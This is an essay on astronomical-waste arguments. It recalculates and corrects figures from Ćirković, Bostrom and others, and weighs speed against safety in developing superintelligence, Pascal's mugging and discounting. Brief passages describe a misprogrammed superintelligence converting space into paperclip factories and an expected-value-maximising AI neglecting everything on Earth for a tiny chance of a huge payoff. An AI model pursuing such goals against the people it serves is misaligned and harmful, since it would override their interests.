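Ćirković estimated this waste for the Local Supercluster, the collection of galaxy groups and clusters that includes the Milky Way and the Virgo cluster. He assumed that our descendants will eventually use all of it, that no other technological civilisation lives there, and that colonisation would follow the same course whenever it began. A delay then costs whatever the stars radiate in the meantime. His estimate for a century takes four steps:

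1. The supercluster is at least 10¹² times as bright as the Sun, which gives out 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts. A century lasts 3.16 × 10⁹ seconds, so the stars radiate about 1.2 × 10⁴⁸ joules.
2. At the Landauer limit for 2.73 kelvin, 2.6 × 10⁻²³ joules per bit, this energy would pay for about 4.6 × 10⁷⁰ bits, which Ćirković rounded to 5 × 10⁷⁰.
3. If the civilisation can put only a tenth of the energy to use, 5 × 10⁶⁹ bits remain.
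4. At 10²³ bits per person, this comes to 5 × 10⁴⁶ lives.

Ćirković printed three exclamation marks after the result.

The fourth step contains a mistake. The figure of 10²³ bits comes from Dyson, who noted that a person gives off about 200 watts of heat at about 300 kelvin. One second of that heat corresponds to roughly 10²³ bits, and Dyson took a second as the length of one moment of consciousness. Ćirković used the same figure for a whole lifetime. On Dyson's definition, the stars waste 5 × 10⁴⁶ seconds of human experience per century, or about 2 × 10³⁷ lives of 80 years (2.5 × 10⁹ seconds each).

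The corrected figure, 2 × 10³⁷ lives, is smaller by a factor of more than two billion, but it would hardly change anyone's mind because it is still far more than anyone can imagine. The exact number therefore cannot have been very important to the argument.

Ćirković ended by warning that, through too much caution about colonising space, humanity might already have lost "a substantial fraction" of all the observer-moments it could have had. His own figures contradict this. He put the supercluster's ordinary matter at about 10¹⁵ solar masses. Most of that is hydrogen, which releases about 0.7% of its mass as energy when it fuses into helium. At 10¹² times the Sun's brightness, the fuel would last for about 100 trillion years. A century therefore uses up only about a trillionth of it, a negligible share of the total even though it represents a vast number of lives.

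### Bostrom's count

Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, began with the same picture of suns "illuminating and heating empty rooms". He cited a shorter version of Ćirković's paper for the claim that each century of delay loses at least 10⁴⁶ lives. He rejected this lower bound because it should have rested on cautious assumptions but instead assumed that a civilisation could make productive use of all the lost entropy, which no known technology comes close to doing. This objection was slightly unfair, since Ćirković had allowed for using only a tenth of the energy, but it still holds because he had also assumed that the computers would use the theoretical minimum energy per bit.

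Bostrom started instead from machines that engineers had at least outlined. An unpublished manuscript by the programmer Robert Bradbury described "Matrioshka brains", nested shells of computers around a star, and Bostrom took from it an estimate of 10⁴² operations per second per star. That estimate is cautious by Ćirković's standards, since at the Landauer limit and 2.73 kelvin the Sun's output could power about 1.5 × 10⁴⁹ bit erasures per second, ten million times as many. Bostrom also made an estimate with biological people only, for readers who doubted that a computer could run a human mind.

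| | Simulated people | Biological people |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stars in the supercluster | 10¹³ | 10¹³ |
| Capacity of each star | 10⁴² operations per second | 10¹⁰ people |
| Needed for each person | 10¹⁷ operations per second | |
| People alive at one time | 10³⁸ | 10²³ |
| Lives lost per second of delay | about 10²⁹ | over 10¹³ |

The last row assumes that a life lasts about a century. Dividing 10³⁸ by the 3.16 × 10⁹ seconds in a century gives 3 × 10²⁸, which Bostrom rounded up. His 10³⁸ lives per century is within a factor of five of Ćirković's result once the mistake about lifetimes is corrected, although the two used different methods.

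Bostrom considered only the supercluster, which was big enough to make his point. He left out the rest of the universe because the larger the region, the more likely it is that someone else will reach part of it first.

At first Bostrom seems to reach the same conclusion as Ćirković, and the first half of his paper is in effect a case for developing technology as fast as possible. Anyone who brings colonisation forward by one second, perhaps by making the economy grow slightly faster, adds 10²⁹ lives, or ten trillion on the biological count. Hardly any charity could compete with that. Like a utilitarian who cares about pleasure, someone who values friendship, noble character or beauty would regret the waste, provided they think value adds up across people and does not fade with time.

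### Why safety beats speed

Bostrom then pointed out that humanity might never colonise space. Galaxies last for billions of years, while people today could change the date of colonisation by years or decades at most. A small change in the probability that colonisation ever happens therefore matters far more than a change in its date. He estimated that reducing existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years.

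He did not show the calculation, but it is short. Suppose that a civilisation filling the supercluster would support N lives a year, that the opportunity lasts for T years, and that humanity survives to take it with probability P. After a delay of *d* years, the expected number of lives is P × N × (T − *d*). Raising P by one percentage point is worth the delay if

(P + 0.01) × N × (T − *d*) > P × N × T,

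which holds when *d* is less than 0.01T ÷ (P + 0.01). If T is a billion years and P starts at 99%, the longest worthwhile delay is 10 million years. If P starts at 50%, it is nearly 20 million. In the other direction, arriving ten years earlier justifies an extra risk of at most one in a hundred million.

N appears on both sides and cancels, so the choice between speed and safety is the same whether delay loses 10²⁹ lives a second or 10¹³. Bostrom's later figure of 10⁵⁸ possible lives would not change it either. The choice depends on how long the delay is compared with the future. The size of the numbers matters only when someone compares reducing existential risk with other causes, such as curing malaria, which raises the separate problem of how seriously to take a tiny probability of a huge benefit.

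The exchange rate between delay and extinction risk depends on several assumptions, some much more than others. Aggregation, the idea that twice as many good lives are twice as good, matters less than one might expect. If extra lives add less and less value once there are a great many, extinction is a smaller loss, but so is a delay that removes a tiny fraction of a very long future. Safety still takes priority over speed, though its advantage over other causes shrinks.

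Bostrom wrote that his conclusion could hold under "some degree" of discounting, but the rate has to be tiny. At 1% a year, cutting risk by one percentage point justifies only a year or two of delay, and anything that happens in the Virgo cluster, after a journey of at least 60 million years, counts for practically nothing. Many philosophers think it wrong to value people less because they live later, so this requirement may be acceptable, but economists who discount the future at ordinary rates cannot use Bostrom's figure.

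Bostrom's figure of ten million years also requires a period of unusual danger followed by a very long period of safety. If people will always face a 1% chance of extinction per century, they can expect about 10,000 more years, and reducing the risk by one percentage point is worth only a century of delay. Someone must also be able to reduce the danger, because a risk that nobody can change gives no reason to wait.

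Finally, the delay must not be dangerous in itself. If the world has a 0.1% chance of destroying itself each year, ten years of waiting adds about one percentage point of risk, and speed may then be safer.

### Hurrying for the sake of safety

Ćirković had used existential risk in this way. He cited Bostrom's work on it and added a term for risk to his formula for observer-moments. A civilisation confined to one planet is easier to destroy than one spread across many stars, so he thought the loss from delay would be even greater than he had calculated. Both men wanted to reduce existential risk, but they disagreed about how. Spreading out protects against an asteroid, and probably against a nuclear war, but it offers much less protection against a superintelligence, which could follow its makers to other stars.

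*Astronomical Waste* does not single out AI. It mentions Vinge's technological singularity only as something that might let people alive today live long enough to enjoy the results of colonisation. In two other papers, Bostrom argues that AI is among the main dangers.

Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, listed eleven ways in which intelligent life from Earth might come to a sudden end, in rough order of probability. A badly programmed superintelligence came fourth, after the deliberate misuse of nanotechnology (microscopic, self-copying robots that could eat the biosphere), nuclear war, and someone turning off a computer simulation in which we live. He also listed a flawed superintelligence among the ways our successors might survive but achieve only a small part of what was possible. Bostrom thought it would be misguided to put the total probability of existential disaster below 25%.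 He proposed a rule of thumb, "Maxipok", of maximising the probability of an outcome that avoids existential disaster. *Astronomical Waste* later gave this rule its utilitarian justification.

However, the 2002 paper did not recommend slowing AI down. Bostrom doubted that anyone could permanently ban a technology with large commercial potential, and suggested trying to change the order in which technologies arrive, so that defences come before the weapons they stop. He wanted superintelligence early because it could help with the other dangers, including nanotechnology, while he thought getting nanotechnology first would do little to make superintelligence safer.

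Bostrom (2003) made the same argument in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* but described the danger more vividly. He imagined a superintelligence whose only goal is to make paperclips, which turns first the Earth and then more and more of space into factories. Yet he concluded that the way to minimise the overall risk was to build superintelligence "with great care, as soon as possible".

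Suppose, for example, nanotechnology and superintelligence each have a 20% chance of destroying humanity, and a safe superintelligence would remove the danger from nanotechnology. If superintelligence comes first, the total risk is 20%. If nanotechnology comes first, humanity has to survive both, and the total risk is 1 − 0.8 × 0.8, or 36%. Now suppose the risk from nanotechnology is only 5%, and people use the extra time to make superintelligence safer. Delaying superintelligence is then better if it lowers the risk from superintelligence from 20% to below about 16%.

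In the same year, Bostrom told utilitarians that a one-percentage-point gain in safety would justify a delay of ten million years, and told people interested in AI to develop it as soon as they could do so carefully. The two recommendations are consistent if other technologies are dangerous enough and waiting does little to make AI safer. The first condition is a judgement about nanotechnology that looks doubtful now, since self-copying robots have not arrived and AI has advanced very quickly. Bostrom hardly discussed the second in these papers. The papers gave reasons to care about the long future and to think AI dangerous, but readers who combined them could still favour either speed or delay.

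Binder (2021) later made the disagreement more precise in *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk*, which weighed the one-off risk of launching an advanced AI against the risks that build up while humanity waits. In this model, humanity should wait as long as the proportional increase in the chance of a good launch from another year of safety work exceeds the chance of some other catastrophe in that year. Binder was surprised by how easily a risk of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity. People who care mainly about their own survival should accept an even higher risk, so better safety techniques might lead them to launch earlier and leave the total risk no lower.

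Some transhumanists thought Bostrom much too cautious. A critic writing for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies called his approach "precautionary rather than proactionary" and wanted more attention to the opportunities that radical change might create. The critic also thought a catastrophe was much more likely to kill a large part of humanity than to kill everyone. That may well be true, but it doesn't affect Bostrom's argument, because extinction can be the disaster most worth preventing even if it isn't the most likely one.

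### The people alive now

The argument for patience assumes that failing to create happy people is a loss. On a person-affecting view it is not, because only the good of people who exist or will exist whatever we choose matters. Hardly any particular person in the far future will exist whatever we choose, since a policy that changes when couples conceive changes which sperm meets which egg, and so who is born. The people born under one policy could not complain that another would have been better for them, because under the other they would never have existed.

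Bostrom discussed this view in a separate section of *Astronomical Waste*. If none of the six billion people then alive would live to see the stars colonised, each would lose about 40 years of life to extinction, or 240 billion years in total. That would be a terrible disaster, though he thought it comparable in scale to poverty, hunger and disease. Reducing existential risk would then be very important but would not outweigh everything else.

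But he did not think anyone could be so sure that current people would miss the colonisation of space. Technological forecasters have a poor record, so it would be rash to put the chance of a breakthrough in life extension, or of a singularity, below 1%. Someone who lived long enough might enjoy billions of years of experience with a greatly enlarged mind. Even a 1% chance of this would be enormously valuable, provided extra years and abilities do not lose value as they accumulate.

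A total utilitarian, who wants the greatest sum of well-being whoever has it, doesn't mind which generation reaches the stars. But speed matters a great deal to someone with a person-affecting view, because everyone who dies of old age first misses out. They have to weigh the risk that people die one by one while they wait against the risk that they all die together. Bostrom had noticed the problem a year earlier in *Existential Risks*, where he remarked that if a desirable future must include people now alive, even a smooth transition 80 years later would be an existential disaster. He left open whether it must include them.

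More than twenty years later, Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, took up this side of the argument at length. He compared building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition, ageing, that will otherwise kill the patient. The simplest calculation assumes that people alive today have 40 years left on average. If superintelligence cured ageing, they might keep the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07% a year, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. Launching immediately then gives a longer life expectancy than never launching if (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is greater than 40, where *x* is the probability that the launch kills everyone. This is true for any *x* below 97%.

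The real choice is usually about when to launch. In Bostrom's basic model, people die at a rate *m₀* of 1/40 a year before the launch and *m₁* of 1/1,400 a year after a successful one. The risk of the launch starts at *p₀* and falls at a continuous rate *r* as safety research advances. The best delay is

*t* = (1/*r*) × ln[*p₀*(*m₀* + *r*) ÷ (*m₀* − *m₁*)],

or zero if the formula gives a negative number. Here are the results for a launch that would at first have a 50% chance of killing everyone:

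| Share of the remaining risk removed each year | Best delay | Risk at launch |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | None | 50% |
| 10% | 9.4 years | 19% |
| 50% | 3.9 years | 3.4% |
| 90% | 1.7 years | 1.0% |

If safety research is very slow, waiting reduces the risk too little to make up for the deaths in the meantime, and if it is very fast, a short wait is enough. Long delays make sense only when research moves at an intermediate pace and the initial risk is high.

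Bostrom argued that discounting future years at 3% lengthens the best delay if life after the launch is no better than life now, but can shorten it if life becomes much better. He thought people should be somewhat more cautious if they value their thousandth year less than their fiftieth, and that people who are old, sick or poor have more reason to want an early launch than people who are young and comfortable. He expected safety research to go fastest just after AGI (artificial general intelligence) exists, when researchers can study the actual system. He therefore suggested moving quickly until then and pausing for months or a few years before full deployment, an approach he summarized as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He warned that a badly designed pause could push the work into secret or military programmes, or become permanent.

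Much of the urgency comes from the assumption that only superintelligence can cure ageing soon. Bostrom calculated that if people became confident that medicine would cut age-related decline by 90% within five years, waiting 50 years for AI would be no worse for them than waiting ten years is now. But he thought large falls in mortality were unlikely to come quickly without superintelligence.

The paper does not retract the argument of 2003. Bostrom still cited it as showing that very long delays can be best from an impersonal standpoint, which also counts people who might never exist. Applying both standpoints to one case shows how much depends on the choice between them. Suppose again that the initial risk is 50% and that research removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year:

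| Whose good counts | What a year of waiting costs | Best delay | Risk at launch |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People alive now | A 2.5% chance of dying | 9 years | 19% |
| Everyone who could ever live, with no other existential risks | One year out of a billion | About 170 years | About 1 in 100 million |
| Everyone who could ever live, with other existential risks of 0.1% a year | A 0.1% chance of losing everything | 38 years | Just under 1% |

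Even in the second row, the best delay is far shorter than ten million years, because hardly any risk is left to remove after 170 years. The third row follows Binder's rule. A modest amount of other danger shortens the wait to less than a lifetime, but the acceptable risk is still about a twentieth of the level acceptable to people who count only those now alive.

Bostrom had planned to include the impersonal analysis in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. In a note at the top of the online version, he explained that he had set it aside to keep the text from growing even longer, and that it "might never get done". He added that finding the best timing all things considered would require taking other factors into account.

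The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström was not satisfied with such disclaimers. In *Full speed ahead!*, he held Bostrom responsible for choosing to publish this half of the analysis first, even though superintelligence might arrive before the other half did. He also objected that the calculation measures people's well-being and mostly ignores what they want. Many people alive now want humanity to continue after they die, so even a person-affecting view could count that wish. Bostrom discussed people's concern for others, but only for others who already exist. Häggström doubted that an average person would accept even a 1% chance of an AI catastrophe in exchange for a thousand-year life.

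The 97% threshold has another odd consequence. Bostrom noted that the risk in his model can also stand for the expected fraction of humanity that a launch would kill. A 96% chance that everyone dies is therefore equivalent in the model to a launch that is certain to kill 96% of people and gives the rest 1,400 years each. Most people would call the second a massacre, however long the survivors lived. Average life expectancy doesn't capture that objection because it doesn't depend on who gains the years and who loses them.

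Finally, Häggström complained that Bostrom did not mention consent. He thought requiring everyone on Earth to agree would amount to a ban, but developers should at least have the support of a solid majority of the world's population before taking such a risk. The same complaint applies to the case for patience. A total utilitarian who strictly followed *Astronomical Waste* would delay a cure for ageing by millions of years to gain one percentage point of safety, and would not need the consent of the people who would die waiting.

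## Huge numbers and tiny probabilities: what astronomical stakes justify

The number of possible future lives can determine which cause to support, though it doesn't affect the choice between speed and safety. Donors can estimate roughly how many lives a malaria charity saves. If extinction would mean the loss of 10¹⁶ lives, or 10⁵², then even a tiny reduction in its probability seems worth more than anything such a charity could do. Between about 2007 and 2015, philosophers, donors and the staff of small research institutes argued over whether this conclusion follows, and whether the case for worrying about AI depended on it.

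### Bostrom's arithmetic

Bostrom (2013) began with a cautious estimate in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*. He assumed that the Earth stays habitable for another billion years and can sustainably support a billion people. That makes 10¹⁸ years of human life, or 10¹⁶ lives of about a century each, without any space travel. Cutting the risk of extinction by one millionth of one percentage point (10⁻⁸) would then save 10⁸ lives in expectation, which is a hundred times better than saving a million people for certain.

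He then added space travel and minds running on computers. Citing his 2003 calculation, he gave a lower bound of 10⁵⁴ years of experience, or 10⁵² lives. He wrote that even if that figure has only a 1% chance of being right, cutting the risk by a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point (10⁻²⁰) is worth 10²⁰ lives, or a hundred billion times a billion.

Bostrom understated his result by a factor of ten billion, because 10⁵² × 0.01 × 10⁻²⁰ is 10³⁰. He also seems to have mistaken seconds for years. He equated 10⁵⁴ years of experience with 10⁷¹ computer operations, but at 10¹⁷ operations per second for each mind, the rate he used in 2003, 10⁷¹ operations give 10⁵⁴ seconds, or about 3 × 10⁴⁴ lives. With both corrections, the answer is 3 × 10²² lives, about 300 times the published figure. The conclusion survives, as it did after Ćirković's mistake about lifetimes. That is a little worrying,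 because a calculation that leads to the same advice despite errors this large hardly works as an estimate.

Bostrom was more careful about the conclusion than people who quote the numbers tend to be. He wrote that "one might consequently argue" that the tiniest reduction in existential risk beats any ordinary good, and he called maxipok a rule of thumb at best. He also reported that people who had studied the question typically put the total existential risk this century at 10% to 20%. So the risk in his paper is substantial, and the tiny numbers describe how much some action might reduce it. Much of the later dispute came from confusing the total risk with the size of the reduction.

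### Pascal's mugging

Yudkowsky's October 2007 blog post *Pascal's Mugging* described a problem with multiplying tiny probabilities by huge stakes. The name alludes to Blaise Pascal's wager, which holds that even a small chance of eternal happiness is reason enough to believe in God. In Yudkowsky's version, a stranger threatens to use "magic powers from outside the Matrix" to simulate and kill 3↑↑↑↑3 people unless the listener hands over five dollars.

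The arrows are a notation for very large numbers. 3↑↑3 is 3 to the power of 3³, about 7.6 trillion. 3↑↑↑3 is a tower of exponents, all 3s, 7.6 trillion levels high. The number with four arrows is far larger. Nobody believes the stranger, but it is hard to justify a probability so low that the threat stops mattering. One commenter suggested that the stranger might be just as likely to kill those people if he got the money, so the two possibilities cancel out. Another replied that people keep their word slightly more often than chance, and with a number this big even a slight difference matters.

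The problem is worse for someone who assigns probabilities by a strict rule. A standard rule in the theory of inference gives a hypothesis that takes *k* bits to write down a starting probability of about 2⁻ᵏ, so each additional 20 bits makes it about a million times less likely. But "3↑↑↑↑3" takes very few bits to write down, so stakes can grow much faster than probabilities shrink. Suppose the *n*th hypothesis on a list has a probability of 2⁻ⁿ and stakes of 3ⁿ. It contributes 1.5ⁿ to the expected value, so each hypothesis contributes more than the one before it, despite being less probable, and the total grows without limit as the list gets longer.

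Yudkowsky worried that an AI might act on the mugger's claim. A person would dismiss the claim as absurd, but a machine built to maximise expected value would have no reason to do so. It might neglect everything on Earth to pursue a tiny chance of an enormous payoff.

Bostrom's *Pascal's mugging*, published in 2009, is a short dialogue in which a mugger promises only finite rewards and Pascal hands over his wallet. In *Pascal's Muggle*, a May 2013 post, Yudkowsky complained that the reward in the dialogue, a quintillion days of happiness, was much too small, because he would readily put the chance that a stranger has such powers below one in a quintillion. The formal problem needs numbers more like a googolplex, which is 1 followed by 10¹⁰⁰ zeros. The observable universe contains only about 10⁸⁰ atoms, and Yudkowsky thought that ordinary hypotheses about it should not cause this sort of problem.

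By that standard, even 10⁵² lives is a small number. This solves the mathematical problem, but a donor can still have trouble with much smaller numbers. Few people can tell a probability of 10⁻¹⁵ from one of 10⁻³⁰, and either would make a project look excellent if 10⁵² lives depended on it.

Hanson suggested penalising claims of influence over many people. Only a few people can ever decide the fate of N others, so before looking at any evidence, your chance of being one of them should be roughly 1/N. This cancels the N in the stakes, so the value of the mugger's offer depends on the evidence for it, however many lives are involved. The idea is related to the doomsday argument, which also treats finding oneself in a very unusual position among many people as suspicious.

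The penalty is too strong when applied to a googolplex. Yudkowsky imagines the mugger tearing open the sky to prove his powers. His victim still refuses, because no human could take in enough evidence to overcome odds of a googolplex to one. She would also have to reject a simple, well-tested theory of dark energy if it implied that our descendants could create a googolplex people.

For the universe we seem to live in, the penalty is manageable. Yudkowsky assumed that the reachable galaxies could support 10⁸⁰ centuries of life, and that their fate depends on the hundred billion or so humans who have lived so far. He put the prior probability of being one of those humans at about 10⁻⁶⁸. Overcoming that prior takes only 226 bits of evidence, and our eyes take in far more than that every second. Whatever we see on Earth is much more likely if we are early humans than if we are someone's distant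 descendants. But it would be just as likely if we were simulated early humans with no galaxies at stake, so the evidence is not quite as decisive as the number of bits suggests.

### Discounting rough estimates

Holden Karnofsky, a founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, thought the problem arose with numbers far smaller than a googolplex. In GiveWell's *Why we can't take expected value estimates literally (even when they're unbiased)* (2011), he objected to ranking charities by multiplying a string of guesses. Suppose someone could save a drowning child by ruining a $1,000 suit, but guesses wildly that the same $1,000 might save two lives if donated to medical research. If they took that guess literally, they would have a reason to let the child drown.

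His remedy was to combine each estimate with what experience suggests about similar things, and to give rough estimates less weight. A website that ranks beers does this by adding ten imaginary average reviews, with a score of 3.66, to every beer's real ones. A beer with three real reviews of 5 then gets a rating of 3.97, lower than the 4.70 for a beer with 200 reviews averaging 4.75.

For charities Karnofsky used a formula that Dario Amodei, who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic, had worked out at GiveWell's request. Suppose that the value of our actions follows a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Someone offers an estimate of X, but the estimate is so rough that its own standard deviation is also X. If each figure counts in inverse proportion to its variance, the adjusted estimate is

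(X ÷ X²) ÷ (1 + 1 ÷ X²) = X ÷ (X² + 1).

A claim of 1 comes out at 0.5, a claim of 10 at about 0.1 and a claim of 1,000 at 0.001. Beyond a certain point, exaggerating a claim makes it less persuasive, and the mugger gets nothing.

This depends on the shape of the curve and on the error growing as fast as the claim. Karnofsky mentioned that one can also apply the formula to logarithms, which seems more suitable if some charities are hundreds of times as effective as others. Suppose that charities typically differ by a factor of ten, and that an estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of a hundred. A charity that looks 10⁸ times as good as average then comes out about 40 times as good. One that looks 10¹⁶ times as good comes out about 1,600 times as good, so the charity with the bigger claim ranks higher again. Karnofsky was right that estimates like Bostrom's need a heavy discount, but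 a donor cannot work out from the mathematics alone how heavy it should be.

The following year Karnofsky (2012), in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, explained why GiveWell would not recommend Yudkowsky's institute. Supporters often told him its goal was so important that it deserved money even if its chance of success was tiny. Karnofsky called this a form of Pascal's mugging, but he spent most of the post on more ordinary objections. He thought even an AI carefully designed to be friendly would have a more than 90% chance of leading to disaster. He preferred "tool" AI, which would work like Google Maps, showing people its answers without acting on them. He complained that the institute had hardly considered this option. He also found the organisation unimpressive. It had lost $118,803 to theft in 2009, when its budget was $541,080.

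Karnofsky suspected that the institute's work, if it affected the risk of extinction at all, would increase it. This objection is much more serious if the stakes are cosmic. Suppose a donation is as likely to raise the risk by 10⁻⁸ as to lower it by 10⁻⁸. Its expected value is then zero, however many lives are at stake. If the donation is slightly more likely to raise the risk, its expected harm grows with the number of lives at stake. Someone who relies on 10¹⁶ lives to justify a tiny effect therefore has to be sure of the direction of the effect, which is often the hardest thing to know in a new field.

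### How small is the chance?

Yudkowsky agreed that tiny probabilities are a bad guide. In April 2013, he wrote in *Being Half-Rational About Pascal's Wager is Even Worse* that people who organise their lives around chances of something like 1 in 10,000 are "almost certainly doomed in practice". He denied that he was doing this. He had earlier put the odds of badly made AI wiping us out at easily more than 10%, and had said he would switch from AI to other neglected existential risks if someone could show the odds were below 1%. He thought that if one project had only a tiny chance of affecting the fate of the world, there should be another with a better chance.

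He also warned against using clever arguments to make probabilities seem small. People can always list a long chain of things that would all have to go right, or compare someone trying to save the world with all the cranks who believed they were saving it. If the world really were in danger, reasoning this way would stop anyone from noticing.

One donor's contribution is still tiny, but Yudkowsky did not think that this made it a Pascal's wager. If spending ten billion dollars on AI safety would lower the risk of extinction by five percentage points, each dollar would lower it by 5 × 10⁻¹² on average. A vote in a national election and a donation to a big vaccination campaign are similarly small parts of a large effort, and people do not usually call them irrational. Yudkowsky thought it mattered whether the whole effort had a reasonable chance of success.

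*PASCAL'S WAGER IS DEFINED BY LOW PROBABILITIES NOT BY LARGE PAYOFFS*, an online argument from the same period, went through one such estimate. The writer, evidently Yudkowsky, was checking a talk that gave an 80% chance that someone eventually builds AI, an 80% chance that it kills us if it has no safeguards, a 40% chance that we manage the safeguards, and a 30% chance that current work is the reason we do. The product is just under 8%, about the odds people accept when they found a company. Another participant objected to the last figure, arguing that a donor needs the probability that we live if this particular organisation gets the money and die if it doesn't, which the participant thought should be very low. This is the strongest reply to Yudkowsky's defence, because it applies even if the danger from AI is great.

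In the same thread, Yudkowsky did rely on cosmic stakes to rank causes. He wrote that existential risk dominates the rest of philanthropy "because of the value of future galaxies". But he refused to use that value to justify a hopeless plan.

Many outsiders still associated work on AI risk with hopeless odds. In August 2015 the journalist Dylan Matthews reported for Vox on a conference at Google for effective altruists, people who try to use evidence to do as much good as they can. Matthews worried that AI was displacing global poverty at such events, and that the argument for focusing on AI risk rested on numbers like Bostrom's. He suggested that the chance of making a difference to AI risk might be only 10⁻⁶⁷, which would make the expected benefit practically zero even with 10⁵² lives at stake.

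Two days later the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander replied with *Stop Adding Zeroes* (2015). In it a researcher is about to run a dangerous program when a tornado carries him off, a meteorite hits him, a bomb blows up the building he lands on, and the lottery ticket in his pocket is his second winner in a row. Alexander's point was that assigning a probability of 10⁻⁶⁷ is absurdly confident, because nobody knows enough about AI to be that sure a donation is useless. An event with that probability is less likely than winning the American Powerball jackpot seven times running with a single ticket each time, at the present odds of one in 292 million.

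Alexander was right about the number, but Matthews had noticed a real weakness. If 10⁵² lives are at stake, a 10⁻⁴⁰ chance of success is worth a trillion lives, and a 10⁻⁶⁰ chance is worth a hundred-millionth of one. Nobody can say which probability is closer to the truth. Anyone who needs the 10⁵² to make the case therefore has to make up the probability's exponent, but someone who thinks the effort has a 1% chance of success can make the case without the 10⁵².

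### Danger that comes back every century

The stakes may also be much smaller than Bostrom's figures suggest. In a later series of posts, *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, the philosopher David Thorstad argued that estimates of the value of reducing existential risk are often inflated, beginning with Bostrom's 10¹⁶ lives. That many people can live only if humanity survives for a billion years, or ten million centuries. To have even a 10⁻⁸ chance of lasting that long, humanity would have to keep the average risk below about two in a million per century. Bostrom's "mere one millionth of one percentage point" is also 10⁻⁸, so if it refers to risk over the whole billion years, a reduction of that size would be a colossal achievement for a species that now faces a risk of 10% or 20% in a single century.

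Suppose instead that it refers to this century only, so that somebody lowers the chance of extinction in the next hundred years by 10⁻⁸. How much good this does depends on what happens afterwards. If the risk in every later century is *r*, and humanity gets through the present one, it can expect about 1/*r* centuries in all, counting this one. With a billion people alive at a time, and lives a century long, the results are:

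| Risk in each later century | Centuries humanity can expect | Lives gained by cutting this century's risk by 10⁻⁸ |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None for a billion years | 10 million | 100 million |
| One in a million | 1 million | 10 million |
| 1% | 100 | 1,000 |
| 20% | 5 | 50 |

Bostrom's figure is in the first row. With a constant risk of 1% per century, the same reduction in risk is worth a hundred thousand times less.

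If the risk is the same *r* in this century too, removing all of it adds *r* × 1/*r*, which is exactly one century, whatever *r* is. A pessimist who puts the risk at 20% and an optimist who puts it at 0.1% should therefore both value a perfectly safe century at one more century of human life. That is a great deal of good, but not an astronomical amount. So anyone who wants to argue from cosmic stakes has to show that the danger will pass, not just that the world is dangerous.

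Bostrom gave three reasons to think existential risk would fall once humanity has developed technology about as far as it can go. A disaster on one planet could not destroy many independent colonies, there would be few dangerous technologies left to discover, and a civilisation with superintelligent advisers would be better at foreseeing trouble. Space colonies offer little protection from a hostile superintelligence, though, and the third reason assumes that people have already built a safe one. That assumption is reasonable for someone who expects a safe superintelligence to end the dangerous period. But then most of the cosmic value of AI safety depends on a belief about what such a machine would do afterwards, and the number of stars is not evidence for that belief.

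Someone who is unsure could average over the possibilities. Suppose there is a 99% chance that the risk stays at 1% per century permanently, and a 1% chance that it vanishes after this century. The 10⁻⁸ cut in risk is then worth about a million lives in expectation, and 99.9% of that value comes from the scenario in which the risk vanishes. This is a mild version of the mugger's trick, in which the possibility that the donor thinks least likely supplies nearly all the expected value. That may be acceptable when the possibility has a 1% chance of being true, but it would not be if the chance were one in a billion.

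Prediction causes a similar difficulty. An action does good in the far future only if it keeps making a difference, and later events may undo its effects long before any extinction. If those effects have a constant chance *q* of disappearing in each century, they last for about 1/*q* centuries, and making them ten times as durable makes them ten times as valuable. Durability matters far more if a civilisation spreads through space at a steady speed. The volume it fills grows with the cube of time, so the value of a lasting improvement is proportional to the integral of t³e^(−qt), which is 6/q⁴. Making the effects ten times as durable then makes them 10,000 times as valuable. The larger the future someone imagines, the more their answer depends on their most optimistic and least testable guess about how long their influence will last.

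### Other ways to change the future

Even if the future is as large as Bostrom thought, preventing extinction is not the only way to affect it. Nick Beckstead (2013) argued in his Rutgers philosophy dissertation, *On the Overwhelming Importance of Shaping the Far Future*, that what matters most in expectation is our effect on "the general trajectory along which our descendants develop". One assumption of his argument, which he called Additionality, is roughly that another period in which good things happen makes history as a whole go better. People with person-affecting views can reject this if the good things happen to people who would not otherwise exist. Beckstead also conceded that preferring a very long shot to a near certainty of doing something very good can seem irrational in extreme cases.

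Beckstead's main amendment to the case for existential risk was that ordinary actions might also shape the far future. The interviewer summed up this argument in *Nick Beckstead on the Importance of the Far Future* (2013), an interview for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, formerly the Singularity Institute. Humanity might survive but end up with a much worse future if conflict and poor decisions dominate its development. Because many outcomes depend on what came before, some things we do today, perhaps including improving government or education, could have "ripple effects" for a very long time. Beckstead counted this in favour of broad and indirect ways of improving the future, though he thought the question far from settled.

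With Bostrom's 10¹⁶ lives, for example, a reform that made all of later history better by one part in a hundred million would be worth as much as his cut in extinction risk. If the future held 10⁵² lives, both would be worth vastly more but still equal, so the size of the future cancels here too. Although a large enough future makes long-run effects matter more than immediate ones, its size is no evidence that AI safety has better long-run effects than good government. Bostrom accepted part of this, writing that saving a billion lives almost certainly matters more for its indirect effect on existential risk, whether good or bad, than for the lives themselves.

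Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* used a similar point to argue against maxipok. The rule works best if nearly every possible future is either close to the best possible or close to worthless, so that all we can do is make the better kind more likely. The paper argues that this is unlikely, partly because different groups may divide future resources and use them differently. It also raises the possibility that values and institutions become fixed this century, in which case improving them now could matter for as long as preventing extinction would.

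In January 2014 Karnofsky and Yudkowsky discussed the consequences for GiveWell's research with Luke Muehlhauser, who ran Yudkowsky's institute. In the transcript, *conversation on existential risk* (2014), Muehlhauser says that the catastrophic risks GiveWell had looked into so far "knowably don't matter", judging by where most of the value lies. Yudkowsky defined an existential risk as anything that stops humanity from colonising the galaxy. By that standard, a disaster with a 90% chance of doing this was ninety times as bad as one with a 1% chance, even if both killed billions of people.

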